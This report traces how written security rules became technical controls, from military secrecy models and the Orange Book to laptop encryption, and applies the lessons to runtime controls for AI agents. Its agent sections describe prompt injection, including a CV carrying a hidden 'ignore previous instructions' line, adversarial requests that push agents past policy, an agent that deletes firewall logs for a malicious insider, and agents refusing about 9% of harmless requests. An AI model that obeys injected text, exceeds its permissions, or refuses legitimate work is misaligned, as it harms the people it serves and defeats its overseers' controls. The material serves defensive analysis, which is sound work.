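# How Written Security Rules Became Technical Controls, and What That Predicts for AI Agents

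## Written rules, technical controls and the stages between them

Organisations protect their information partly by writing down what people may do with it, and partly by installing technical controls that stop them from doing anything else. The same rule can take either form. "Do not send customer data outside the company" may be a line in the staff handbook, which employees can follow, forget or ignore. It may also be a filter that inspects every message leaving the company and blocks any that contains customer records. Many security rules began as written instructions and later became technical controls, but many others never did. The difference matters again now that companies let AI systems act on their behalf, because many of the rules for those systems are still only written instructions.

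A *written rule* is a security requirement in a policy, contract, standard or law that people have to follow by their own effort. A *technical control* is a hardware or software mechanism that makes breaking the rule impossible or blocks attempts to break it. The distinction dates back to at least 1975, when Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* noted that contracts or barbed wire fences could sometimes provide part of the protection in place of the computer. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes *technical controls*, which the information system itself executes, from *operational controls*, which people execute.

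The line between the two categories is not always sharp, which is why NIST dropped them from its main catalogue of security controls. For borderline cases, it helps to ask what happens when somebody tries to break the rule. The rule has a technical control behind it if the attempt fails, but it is still a written rule if the attempt succeeds and an auditor may find out later, even if a lot of software is involved.

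A written rule usually loses some of its meaning when it becomes a technical control. A handbook rule against sending customer data outside the company isn't meant to stop a salesperson from emailing a customer her own invoice, and colleagues understand this without being told. A filter needs definitions of "customer data" and "outside", and if they are crude, it will block the invoice. Some rules can't be reduced to a definition at all. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) contrasts a list of forbidden words, which a machine can check with certainty, with the instruction to prevent hateful speech, which a trained classifier can only attempt to follow.

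### The five stages and how to date them

A *trigger* is whatever moves a rule from one stage to the next: a breach, a law, a cheaper tool, an insurer's demand, or a decision by a gatekeeper. A *gatekeeper* is a company that can enforce a rule by refusing whatever breaks it, because so many others depend on its product. A browser maker, for example, can have its browser refuse to open a website that breaks the rule.

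Written rules seldom become technical controls in one step, so this section separates the process into five stages. The table shows the customer-data rule at each stage.

| Stage | The customer-data rule at this stage | What dates it | What is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | A policy or contract forbids sending the data out | The earliest document that states the rule | Later recollections that everyone knew |
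| Enforceable | A company can get a filter that works | The first release, or a report of a running system | A design or a patent |
| Required | Companies without a filter face a penalty | The day the duty takes effect | Voluntary guidance, or the day a legislature passes the law |
| Default | Mail products arrive with the filter on | Release notes for the version that changed the setting | An option that users must find and switch on |
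| Refused | Mail cannot leave unless a filter has checked it | The day rejection begins | The announcement of a deadline |

The *lag* is the number of years between two of these stages, and it depends heavily on which dates one picks. Suppose a legislature passes a law, the duty takes effect two years later, and the regulator issues its first fine three years after that. The rule could be said to have become "required" at any of those three points, which span five years. This report uses the date the duty takes effect and records the first penalty separately. When a company gradually turns on a setting for its users, the lag is a range based on the start and end of the roll-out.

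Official documents are easy to assign to the wrong stage. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which lists ten practices for handling incidents with advanced AI systems. Some of the practices are quite specific, but the document describes them all as voluntary, so it is evidence only for the written stage.

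The stages do not have to occur in the order shown in the table. A gatekeeper can make a control the default, or refuse anything that lacks it, without a law requiring it. A tool may also exist for years before anyone writes the rule it could enforce. Rules can move back to an earlier stage when a vendor turns a setting off again or a regulator withdraws a requirement.

People use "standard" for anything from a common recommendation to a universal practice, which makes forecasts about standard controls hard to check. From here on, a control is *standard* if it is the default in the products that account for most of the use, or if somebody requires it and penalizes those who don't comply. The first condition counts use rather than products because even ten careful vendors change little if they have few customers between them. The second excludes laws that nobody enforces. A control can be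 standard in one industry or country and not in another, so any claim that a control is standard needs to specify the group it covers.

### Agents, tool calls and runtime controls

An *AI agent* is an AI model with tools that let it take actions as well as write text. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, stress that the model chooses which actions to take, how many and in what order while it works. Two runs of the same task can therefore involve different actions, so there is no single behaviour to approve in advance.

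A *tool call* is an agent's request to act on something outside the model, such as by running a command or sending a payment. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the developer documentation for its Claude models, describes the process. The developer gives the model a list of tools and the form of input that each one takes. To use a tool, the model writes out the tool's name and inputs, then stops. The developer's program, never the model, performs the operation and sends back the result. The cycle repeats until the model makes no further requests.

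So there is ordinary software between the request and the act, and a check can go there. A *runtime control* is a technical control that checks or limits an agent's actions while it is working. Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a system built around this division, in which the model proposes an action and the host program decides whether to authorise it. Under the customer-data rule, an agent might ask to email a spreadsheet to an outside address. The check looks at the recipient and the attachment, then either hands the request to the mail program or returns a refusal. (The requirements for a trustworthy check are much older than agents and go by the name of the reference monitor, a component that checks every access, resists tampering and is small enough to analyse.)

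Who can install the check depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's program usually gets information about an action only after it has happened. In those cases, Anthropic would have to install any check that runs before the action.

Other runtime controls limit what the agent can misuse. *Least privilege* means giving a user or program only the access that its task requires, and Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly because it limits the damage from an accident or error. Agents often have more access than they need. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with agencies from four other countries, describes a hypothetical agent that installs software updates and has write access to the whole file system. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also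 clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. Without write access to the logs, it could still have installed the patch but could not have destroyed the evidence in them.

But least privilege has a limit. An agent that answers customers' questions may need access to both the customer database and the email account, and those two permissions are enough to leak the database. As Kaptein and colleagues point out, reading a record and sending an email are each harmless. The breach comes from doing one after the other, and a simple list of permissions does not record that sequence.

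### Why an instruction in a prompt is still a written rule

The easiest way to give an agent a rule is to put it in the prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. Baracaldo calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement. Software developers do it on a large scale, through instruction files for their coding agents. *ActPlane* (2026) examined these files in 64 popular software projects and classed 64% of the statements in them as policies.

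Such an instruction belongs with the staff handbook, even though it is text inside a computer system and a machine acts on it. The three US agencies, NIST, NSA and CISA, group it with technical controls. Their list includes clear instructions to the agent about the scope of its task and, two items later, a strict list of the network addresses it may reach. The network list blocks a forbidden connection when the agent attempts it, whereas an instruction can only influence what the agent attempts.

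Putting a written policy in an agent's prompt greatly reduces violations, on the best recent measurement. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 with a series of requests that another model had written to get it to break a policy, for instance by transferring more money than a limit allowed. Every violation used a tool that the policy permitted, so the agent had to check the amount or the record involved. Without the policy in its prompt, the agent had no way of knowing the rule, and it carried out a forbidden call in over 98% of these episodes. With the policy in the prompt, it did so in between 13% and 15%. The agent also turned down about 9% of harmless requests.

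The 13–15% rate is for hostile requests, so it does not show how often an agent would break rules in normal work. But an attacker can try again. If attempts were independent (they probably are not entirely), five at 14% each would give a better than even chance that at least one succeeds.

Prompts work less well when the agent cannot see the facts that a rule depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tested a prompt that contained the organisation's rules but not the details needed to apply them, and violations fell only from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases. The kind of rule also seems to matter. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that helped people to reflect, and found that it followed rules that could be checked by counting, such as a limit of two sentences per reply, but not rules about its manner, such as not being overly agreeable. The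 audit covered one model under two prompts, so I would not rely on it heavily.

The more serious weakness is that other people can write to the agent too. In *prompt injection*, someone plants text in material the agent reads, and the agent treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. One applicant hides a line in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. The model predicts what comes next from a single stream containing both the recruiter's request and the applicant's text, and nothing inside it enforces a boundary between the two. David C thinks developers may never fully cure this, and advises them to limit the system's actions with safeguards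 that do not themselves rely on a language model.

A control outside the agent does not depend on the agent choosing to follow the rules. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a system that refuses a prohibited action even if an injected instruction persuades the agent to attempt it. This protects only against actions that the policy covers, and only if every action passes through the check.

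Some runtime controls are less predictable. Shang and colleagues also trained a separate model to check each proposed call against the policy, and forbidden calls still got past it in about 8% of the hostile episodes. The model counts as a runtime control because it sits outside the agent and can stop the call. A few lines of code that compare a payment with a $500 limit avoid this problem, but they work only if someone has translated the policy into code.

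### The choice of cases

Each historical case in the following sections has a rule stated in a document and an outcome with a known date. The outcome may be a control that most people now use, a tool that few adopted or a requirement that its makers withdrew. The cases include failures because successes alone could not show which triggers make a difference. Even if a public breach came before every success, many other breaches might have led to no control.

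Even so, successes are easier to find than failures, because a control that becomes the default leaves behind release notes, deadlines and sometimes fines, while a rule that stalls may leave only the original document. The share of successes among the cases therefore probably overstates the chance that a written rule becomes a technical control.

The measured lags are biased in the same direction. If a rule took eight years to become a default, its lag is known, but if a rule from 1990 still has no working tool, we know only that its lag is at least 36 years. An average over the finished cases leaves out the unfinished ones, so it is too short, and a forecast for AI agents based on it would be too early.

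## Making a rule checkable by machine: military secrecy rules, 1967 to 1999

Under the US military's secrecy rules, a classified document carries a label (Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, in ascending order), and people may read it only if their clearance is at least as high. Comparing the two levels takes no judgement, so the rule looked ideal for a technical control. The Department of Defense tried for about thirty years to make this comparison a normal feature of operating systems. It largely failed, although simpler access controls spread through the industry during the same years.

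### From locked vaults to a reference monitor

In the early 1960s, the military could protect a computer by running one job at a time in a locked vault and giving access only to people with the necessary clearance. This was no longer enough once time-sharing let many people use one machine at once from terminals in other buildings, with their programs and data together in its memory. The most extreme case Ware recalled in *Computer Security Policy Issues* (1987) was a contractor's computer that was meant to support the secret development of a fighter aircraft and also serve some 1,500 commercial terminals in unprotected places.

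Willis Ware of the RAND Corporation chaired the task force that the Pentagon set up in October 1967 to deal with such cases. The task force concluded in the Defense Science Board's *Security Controls for Computer Systems* (1970) that existing technology could protect secrets on a shared computer if every user had a clearance and guards protected the terminals and lines. Nobody could yet build a system that was safe with uncleared users on ordinary lines. Without a technical control, the only safe way to apply the written rule was to ban shared computers. The task force pointed out that the security directives then in force did prohibit them altogether, and asked the Pentagon to change the directives.

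Ware's group decided to copy the paper rules into the computer rather than design better ones. They thought computer people would never manage to restructure the classification system, and that staff who had spent their careers with paper would have to feel comfortable with the result. An appendix set out the access rules as a complete set of logical equations, so by 1970 a machine could evaluate them. The remaining difficulty was to build a mechanism that users could not bypass.

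ADEPT-50, a time-sharing system that the System Development Corporation built for an IBM computer in the late 1960s, already tried to enforce such rules. Pentagon staff used it during the Vietnam War. It gave each new file the highest label of anything its author had opened during the session, and allowed access only to people who could open all of those files. Schaefer, who worked on the system, recalls in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?* that this confused and frustrated its users. They would close a file and find that it had become inaccessible, and the list of people allowed to open it often shrank to one person. ADEPT-50 probably marks the enforceable stage for the secrecy rules, but it enforced a cruder rule than the one its users had followed on paper.

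In 1972 the Air Force commissioned a panel of experts to find a better approach. The panel estimated that the lack of secure shared computers was costing the Air Force $100 million a year, partly because it had to run separate machines for separate levels of secrecy. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reported the panel's finding that existing systems guarded only against accidents, because their designers had never expected a legitimate user to write a program that attacked the machine. As far as the panel knew, testers who tried such attacks had succeeded every time. Fixing the flaws they found didn't show that a system was free of others.

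Anderson's remedy was the reference monitor, which compares each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor has to resist tampering, check every access and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it works. Any program allowed to bypass it becomes part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standards.

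The Honeywell 635, a commercial computer of the time, met none of the three requirements. It had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But a program had to call the operating system to read a file or print a page, and the hardware suspended the confinement while most of the operating system ran, so the check did not cover every access. Anderson considered treating the operating system itself as the monitor, but with its supporting software it contained between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse, and testers had repeatedly broken into it.

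Keeping the monitor small was difficult. *Mathematics, Technology, and Trust* (MacKenzie and Pottinger, 1997) describes an early demonstration *kernel*, the software part of a reference monitor, with about 1,000 instructions. The kernel that Digital Equipment Corporation built for its VAX computers in the 1980s had almost 50,000 executable statements. The drafters of the official criteria eventually asked for a mechanism with a sufficiently simple organisation instead of a small one. In 2009, 37 years after Anderson's report, researchers unveiled seL4, a landmark in the full analysis he wanted. According to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025), mathematical proofs connect the security properties of this small kernel to its actual code.

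### The two Bell–LaPadula rules

A monitor needs an exact rule to check. Bell and LaPadula began to work one out in *Secure Computer Systems* (1973) at the MITRE Corporation, a government-funded research organisation, and refined it over the next three years. Their model has *subjects*, which are users and the programs running on their behalf, and *objects*, such as files. Every user has a fixed clearance and, for each working session, a *current level* at or below that clearance.

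Rushby (1986), in *The Bell and La Padula Security Model*, restated the model in modern notation. Let *observe* be the set of pairs (u, n) in which subject u can read object n, and let *alter* be the set of pairs in which u can write to n. Leaving out the symbol for the state of the system, the rules are:

- No read up: if (u, n) ∈ observe, then clearance(u) ≥ classification(n).
- No write down: if u is not a trusted subject and (u, n) ∈ alter, then classification(n) ≥ current-level(u). If u is not a trusted subject and (u, n) ∈ observe, then current-level(u) ≥ classification(n).

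The sign ≥ means "at least as high as", but it also covers restrictions on secrets reserved for people who need them for their work. If someone has a Top Secret clearance but no permission to see nuclear information, the monitor refuses them access to a Secret file about warheads, because neither their label nor the file's is higher than the other.

The rule against writing down has no close equivalent on paper. An office trusts a cleared officer not to copy a Secret document into an unclassified one, but the officer cannot vouch for every program she runs. One might be a *Trojan horse*, which does its visible job while quietly copying secrets into a file that anyone can open. Bell and LaPadula avoided the huge task of inspecting every program for hidden behaviour by forbidding all programs to write to a lower level than the one they were working at, so that a Trojan horse could not copy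 secrets into a lower-level file.

Suppose a computer holds two files, a Secret war plan and an Unclassified canteen menu. An officer has a Secret clearance and a clerk has none. The rules give them the following access.

| Who is working | Secret war plan | Unclassified menu |
|---|---|---|
| Officer, session at Secret | Read and write | Read only |
| Officer, session at Unclassified | Add text without reading | Read and write |
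| Clerk, session at Unclassified | Add text without reading | Read and write |

The monitor stops the clerk from reading the plan because his Unclassified clearance is below Secret. The officer can read it, but while she works at Secret, neither she nor any ordinary program she runs can change the menu. The model also lets the clerk add text to a war plan he cannot read, because the two rules protect only secrecy and adding text doesn't leak a secret.

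Bell and LaPadula proved that if a system starts in a secure state and every change preserves the rules, it stays secure. A monitor therefore has to check only one change at a time, which made the model attractive to builders. But the proof depends on a narrow meaning of "secure". In 1985 John McLean, of the Naval Research Laboratory, described an imaginary System Z that responds to any request by lowering every label to the lowest level. All users can then read everything without breaking either rule. Specialists disagreed about whether System Z refuted the model, but it showed that someone also has to control who may change the labels.

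### The officer's unclassified reply

Suppose the officer receives a Secret message asking whether a supply flight can land on Tuesday. She needs to send an uncleared civilian dispatcher the word "yes", which is not secret. Her session is at Secret, because otherwise she could not have opened the message. The reply is an Unclassified object, so the monitor blocks her from writing it.

She could end the session, start another at Unclassified and type her answer from memory. That would comply with the model but be impractical for a message office. She would also still have to decide which parts of what she remembers are secret, as she did under the paper rule. The monitor cannot make that decision because it compares labels, not the meaning of the text. Bell and LaPadula acknowledged that their model protected the containers of information rather than the information itself.

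They dealt with such cases by exempting certain "trusted" subjects from the rule against writing down. The trusted subject might be a release program that displays the reply, asks the officer to confirm that it is unclassified and then sends it. With this exemption, the proof no longer covers the whole system. It shows only that no secret can leak through an ordinary program, so somebody has to establish separately that each trusted program behaves properly. If a Trojan horse in the officer's word processor had hidden part of the Secret message in the formatting of the reply, the screen would still show "yes", and she would confirm that the reply was unclassified.

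Designers could not keep these exemptions rare. A program that manages a shared print queue has to read Top Secret documents and also write to the queues for lower levels, so it needs an exemption. Backup programs and network connections need exemptions too. Honeywell's SCOMP, a secure communications computer, was one of the strictest systems anyone completed. It had a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code and about 10,000 more lines of trusted software outside the kernel.

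The Naval Research Laboratory's Military Message Experiment tested the model in practice. According to Lipner's *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book*, a system based on the model was almost unusable for email at several levels of secrecy, and people found it hard to use securely. Lipner concludes that nobody could work with the model without exceptions, and that the exceptions undermined its logic. He also mentions informal reports that the controls were useful at the Air Force Data Services Center, where programmers with Secret clearances shared a machine with analysts who used Top Secret data. The controls may have been more useful there because the programmers seldom had to move information down a level, whereas people answering messages do so all day.

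Information could also leak without any forbidden access. A typical system stops one program from changing a file while another is reading it. A Trojan horse working at Top Secret can open an unclassified file for reading to signal "1" and leave it closed to signal "0". A program at the unclassified level keeps trying to write to the file and notes when it fails. Each step obeys both rules, but the secret leaks one bit at a time. Specialists call this a *covert channel*. In the 1970s builders found that they could slow such channels but not remove them all.

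### The Orange Book and its market

The Pentagon had at first planned to develop secure systems through its own contractors. In the late 1970s, Stephen Walker, an official in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, pushed instead for what Ware describes as a deal with industry. Computer companies would pay to build security into their ordinary products, and the government would test and certify the results free of charge. Ware later said there had been little discussion of whether commercial customers would want the same protection as the armed forces, or whether a product would still be on the market by the time the government finished testing it.

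The testing centre opened within the NSA in 1981. In August 1983 it published its criteria, which became known as the Orange Book after the colour of the cover, and the Department of Defense made them a formal standard in 1985. The book distinguishes *discretionary* controls, under which users decide who else may open their files, from *mandatory* controls, which apply label rules that users cannot waive. The table combines Lipner's counts of completed evaluations with the summary of each class in the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991).

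| Class | What it required | Evaluations, 1984–1990 | Evaluations, 1991–1998 |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | Nothing (for systems that failed to reach a higher class) | – | – |
| C1 | Basic discretionary controls | 1 | 0 |
| C2 | Individual logins, records of security events and finer discretionary controls | 12 | 20 |
| B1 | Labels and mandatory controls | 4 | 24 |
| B2 | A formal security policy and attention to covert channels | 2 | 4 |
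| B3 | A full reference monitor | 0 | 5 |
| A1 | The functions of B3, with mathematical verification of the design | 1 | 3 |

The centre's staff expected companies to get their existing products through C2, add labels to reach B1 and then go on to the higher classes, where they thought the important work lay. They called B1 the "training wheels" for mandatory controls. By 1990 only two general-purpose operating systems, SCOMP and Honeywell's Multics, and one secure network product had reached B2 or above. Three products had reached B1, one of them in two versions.

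The main reason was a lack of buyers. SCOMP sold fewer than 30 copies. When Honeywell considered a successor, its marketing staff estimated that an A1 rating would enlarge the market by at most 5% over B3, and the company gave up on further mathematical proofs. Digital began planning its secure VAX system in 1981 but did not start full trials with outside users until late 1989. By then customers were moving from shared machines to workstations, the intended hardware was slow and expensive for its age, and export controls threatened foreign sales. Digital cancelled the product in 1990. Lipner was the manager responsible and had sat on Anderson's panel, so his history is partly an account of his own decisions. But MacKenzie and Pottinger, who interviewed many other participants, describe the same cycle. Development and evaluation took so long that secure products were expensive and out of date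 when they arrived. Government buyers then waived their own security requirements and bought something cheaper, and the low sales further raised the cost of each copy.

Evaluation was unpredictable even at the lower classes. IBM expected its access-control product RACF to qualify for C2, and an early draft of the criteria had cited it as an example. RACF received C1 in 1984, apparently because it did not ensure that a new file was free of data from deleted ones. IBM's engineers thought this protection would slow the system too much, though a competing product had it and reached C2. The Orange Book was precise but still needed interpretation. Evaluators and companies argued about the meaning of terms such as "named objects", and the evaluators made the final decision. The people who wrote the criteria had worked together for years and knew what they meant, but other people had to apply them.

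The government then aimed for a lower rating. A 1987 policy told agencies that handled national security information to use C2 systems, and the testing centre promoted it under the slogan "C2 by '92". Lipner suspects that the shortage of highly rated products and the known weaknesses of the model contributed to the change. The policy moved discretionary controls towards the required stage, but not the secrecy rules. Agencies could comply easily, because most companies put their standard operating systems through C2 evaluation and it was hard to buy one that had not been evaluated.

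Lipner thinks the evaluation counts suggest the policy worked, but the timing makes this less certain. Companies completed nine C2 evaluations from 1987 to 1992 and eighteen in the following six years, so most of the increase came after the target date. Testing delays could explain some of that. B1 evaluations also rose, although the policy did not require them, and repeated evaluations of the same products inflate the figures. Across all classes, the centre finished two to four evaluations a year until 1991. The number peaked at 17 in 1994 and fell to three by 1998.

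By then other governments had set up their own schemes, and a company selling on both sides of the Atlantic had to have its products evaluated twice. An international agreement signed in 1999 replaced both the Orange Book and its European counterpart with the Common Criteria. The new scheme made evaluation more widely acceptable but did not revive demand for mandatory secrecy controls. Researchers who looked for flaws in commercial software were finding that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American body running the scheme decided that broad evaluations of operating systems did not provide enough security to justify their cost.

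C2's features have fared much better. Individual logins, records of security events and file permissions are now ordinary parts of an operating system. Lipner considers it an open question whether the Orange Book caused this, since companies might have added the same features anyway. The programme's early drafts give his doubt some support. They listed three access-control products already on sale for IBM mainframes in 1982 as candidates for C2, so at least some customers were buying such controls before the criteria existed. The programme may still have made the controls more uniform or brought them to some products sooner. Testing this would require comparing similar companies with and without government customers, which the evaluation counts don't allow.

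The mandatory secrecy rules were in writing before computers existed, and a machine could enforce a version of them by the late 1960s, but more than fifty years later they are still not a default on ordinary computers. Mandatory controls as a mechanism have been adopted more widely. Android phones, for example, use SELinux, a system originally developed at the NSA, mostly to limit which resources each program can reach rather than to separate Secret from Top Secret information.

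### Which rules a monitor can enforce

Lack of demand explains much of this history, but monitors could not enforce some rules however great the demand. In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Fred Schneider, a computer scientist at Cornell University, considered monitors that watch a program as it runs and halt it when its next step would break a rule. He showed that such a monitor can enforce a rule only if every violation happens at an identifiable step and nothing the program does afterward can undo it. Computer scientists call these rules *safety properties*.

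One of Schneider's examples is a rule that a program may not send a message after it has read a certain file. The monitor needs two states. It allows sending in the first and, once the program reads the file, moves permanently to the second, where it blocks sending. Because the monitor keeps a record of the read, it can stop the kind of leak that a simple list of permissions misses. But it also blocks later messages that contain nothing from the file.

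A monitor that can only stop a program cannot enforce a rule that something good must eventually happen. Suppose a clinic must answer every patient who asks for a copy of her records. However long the clinic has taken, it could still answer tomorrow, so there is no step at which the monitor can detect a violation. Adding a 30-day deadline makes a failure visible on day 31, but stopping the clinic's software then will not send the records. Policy engines for AI agents have the same limit if they can only allow or deny actions. Later researchers studied monitors that can also insert or suppress actions. These can enforce more rules, but only where the monitor can carry out the missing action itself.

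Schneider's analysis also helps to explain the trouble with the secrecy rules. Whether a run obeys the rule "No secret may influence what an uncleared person sees" depends on what would have happened in other runs, with different secrets. A blocked write to a file, for example, reveals something only if the write would have been allowed had the secret been different. A monitor observes only the current run, so it cannot check this. Bell and LaPadula made the rule checkable by replacing it with a similar one about labels, but the new rule blocks the officer's harmless "yes" and misses the covert channel.

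Most businesses cared more about other rules than about secrecy. Banks, for example, worry more about somebody altering the accounts than about disclosure. David Clark, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, proposed a model for such organisations in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). The model uses two old bookkeeping practices. Employees may change important records only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent, and no one person may carry out every step of a sensitive transaction. In a purchasing department, for instance, one clerk orders the goods, another confirms that they have arrived and a third pays the bill.

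In Clark and Wilson's model, the computer keeps a list of permitted combinations of user, program and data. The clerk who orders goods can run the ordering program on the order file, but cannot run the payment program or edit the accounts directly. The computer enforces four of the model's nine rules, including the restriction to listed combinations and the requirement to verify each user's identity. People certify the other five, confirming, for example, that the payment program keeps the books in balance and that the list separates the clerks' duties. The computer can block a combination that is not on the list, but it cannot check whether the list is a good one. This division matches commercial practice better than the Orange Book did, which the National Research Council criticised for its weak support for separating duties and its neglect of data integrity.

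Health privacy law shows how far a machine can apply rules that lawyers wrote for people. The privacy rule under the US Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) of 1996 governs when hospitals and insurers may disclose medical information. In *Policy Auditing over Incomplete Logs* (2011), Deepak Garg, Limin Jia and Anupam Datta used a formal logic that could express all 84 of the rule's clauses about disclosure. But a machine may not be able to decide all 84 by itself. One provision, for example, permits disclosure when a doctor believes in good faith that it is necessary to prevent a serious and imminent threat. A program can represent that belief with a symbol, but the hospital's records may not show whether the doctor held it.

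A machine can therefore settle fewer clauses than it can express, and how many it can settle depends on what the hospital records. If staff must enter the purpose of each disclosure, the program can check whether the law allows that purpose, but not whether staff entered it truthfully. Garg, Jia and Datta designed their program to check whatever conditions it can from the log and return the rest, to be checked when more information arrives or by a person who can judge them.

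## Legal duties after a failure: laptop encryption and automated trading

The Pentagon's secrecy controls had a detailed specification but hardly any buyers. A legal duty can create demand where the market does not, and governments often impose one after a publicised failure. Laptop encryption in the United States and automatic checks on share orders both became legal duties this way. Both rules are easy for a machine to apply, because software can check whether a disk is encrypted or an order exceeds a limit. Getting organisations to install the controls everywhere they were needed was harder.

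### The veterans' data and the encryption memo

On May 3, 2006, a burglar stole a laptop and an external hard drive containing personal information on about 26 million veterans and service members from the home of a US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) employee. According to the VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Issues Related to the Loss of VA Information*, the department's Secretary did not hear about the theft for almost two weeks, and Congress and the veterans did not find out until May 22.

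A month later, Clay Johnson, a deputy director of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), responded with memo M-06-16, *Protection of Sensitive Agency Information* (Johnson, 2006). He recommended that agencies encrypt all data on mobile computers and devices unless a senior official declared in writing that the data were not sensitive. He also recommended requiring a second proof of identity for remote logins and logging every extract from a sensitive database. He gave agencies 45 days to put these measures in place.

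OMB could move quickly because the rule and the tools already existed. It took its checklist from a catalogue of controls that NIST had published in February 2005, and agencies already had to apply those controls to their more sensitive systems. Microsoft had included file encryption in Windows since 2000. CIO Insight's *New Federal Data-Protection Guidelines Unveiled* (2006) listed other recent data thefts at the tax service, the Navy, the Department of Agriculture and the Federal Trade Commission. The FBI recovered both devices from the VA theft at the end of June and, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report Faults VA on Stolen Laptop*, determined that nobody had accessed the data.

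Johnson was far too optimistic in writing that most agencies already had the recommended safeguards in place. OMB turned the recommendation into a requirement in May 2007, and that summer the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked 24 major agencies about their progress. GAO's *Information Security* (2008) reported that about 70% of their laptops and handheld devices still had no encryption, more than a year after Johnson's memo. Six agencies had encrypted at least 80% of these devices, but eight had encrypted less than 20%. Agencies did much better with data sent over the internet, and 18 of the 23 that answered encrypted nearly all of it. One likely reason is that an agency can protect its network connections centrally but has to install disk encryption on every machine.

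Some agencies were also unsure whether they had to encrypt portable drives, because the memo referred to "mobile computers/devices". OMB officials told GAO in April 2008, nearly two years after the theft, that the phrase included portable drives, but none of their memos made this clear. The ambiguity mattered because the VA breach itself involved a portable drive. *Report Reveals VA Breach Specifics* (Mark, 2006) reported that the veterans' records were on the stolen external drive and that the stolen laptop contained no VA data.

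The federal duty only loosely fits the required stage, because OMB does not fine other agencies. The default stage came much later, when Microsoft began turning on disk encryption automatically with Windows 8.1 in 2013, on computers with suitable hardware. Microsoft extended this to most new installations of Windows 11 in 2024. Laptops have not reached the refused stage, because a laptop without encryption still works normally.

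### Breach laws that exempt encrypted data

State breach notification laws encourage encryption without requiring it. Since July 2003, California has required organisations to notify people when somebody obtains their *unencrypted* personal information. Every other state eventually passed a breach notification law, generally with a similar exemption for encrypted data.

Suppose a company loses a laptop with records on 50,000 customers. If the disk is encrypted, the company only has to replace the laptop. Otherwise, it has to write 50,000 letters, answer the calls and probably explain the loss to reporters. The company can still choose not to encrypt, but it then runs a risk it could have avoided for the price of some software. Insurers apply similar pressure.

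Congress applied this approach to health records in the HITECH Act of 2009. Hospitals and insurers that lose "unsecured" health information must notify patients, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) treats properly encrypted information as secured. If a breach affects 500 people or more, the organisation must also tell HHS, which publishes the incident.

How well an encryption exemption works depends on how it defines encryption. California's original law exempted encrypted data even if the thief had also taken the key. Legislators closed this gap with a change that took effect in January 2017. HHS had already excluded such cases from its own exemption in its 2009 guidance.

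### Hospitals and the word "addressable"

HIPAA's privacy rule is difficult to formalise, but its security rule, which HHS adopted in 2003, deals with more mechanical matters such as encryption. HHS made encryption an "addressable" specification rather than a required one. A hospital must assess whether encryption is reasonable and appropriate for it, and encrypt if it is. Otherwise, the hospital must write down its reasons and adopt an equivalent measure where that is reasonable. A hospital could therefore leave its laptops unencrypted and still comply with the law, in some cases with only a memo explaining why.

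The wording also made penalties hard to defend. HHS imposed a $4.3 million penalty on the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas after a thief stole an unencrypted laptop and staff lost two unencrypted USB drives. In 2021 a federal appeals court threw out the penalty, holding that the rule required the hospital to have an encryption mechanism, which it had, but not to ensure that the mechanism protected every device.

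Encryption software also may not prevent data losses. Miller and Tucker (2011), in *Encryption and the Loss of Patient Data*, studied hospitals because, unusually, data existed on which of them had adopted encryption software over time. They compared adoption with publicised losses of patient data, adjusting for other hospital characteristics. Adoption was not associated with fewer losses, and it was associated with more publicised cases of internal fraud and lost equipment.

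This does not show that encryption causes losses. Hospitals may have bought the software because they were digitising more records, and Miller and Tucker found that hospitals with more digitised records had more breaches. A hospital that owns encryption software may not have installed it on every laptop, and encryption cannot stop an employee who is entitled to open the records. Staff may also take less care of equipment they believe is safe. But notification laws often let hospitals leave lost encrypted devices unreported, which should have made adopters look better than they were. The study counts incidents rather than harm to patients, so encryption could still have protected the contents of many lost laptops. The study is decent evidence that buying encryption software is not enough, but much weaker evidence about what happens when every device is encrypted.

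In December 2024, HHS proposed to abolish the addressable category and require encryption of patient data, both stored and in transit, with limited exceptions. The current rule stays in force until HHS takes final action. The government's September 2025 regulatory agenda scheduled that action for May 2026, but the next agenda delayed it by more than a year, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

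The proposal met strong resistance. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports nearly 5,000 comments and a letter in which more than 100 health systems and other providers asked HHS to withdraw the changes. *The Security Snooze Button* (2026) comes from the EHR Association, which represents companies that make electronic health record software and would have to do much of the work. It reports broad support for mandatory encryption, but says that commenters found the requirements too rigid and the cost estimates far too low. HHS had allowed two hours for an annual compliance audit, whereas the association estimated that a single software developer would need more than 12,700 hours for all compliance work. Most of the duties would apply 180 days after the final rule took effect, but the association wanted at least 18 months for the larger ones.

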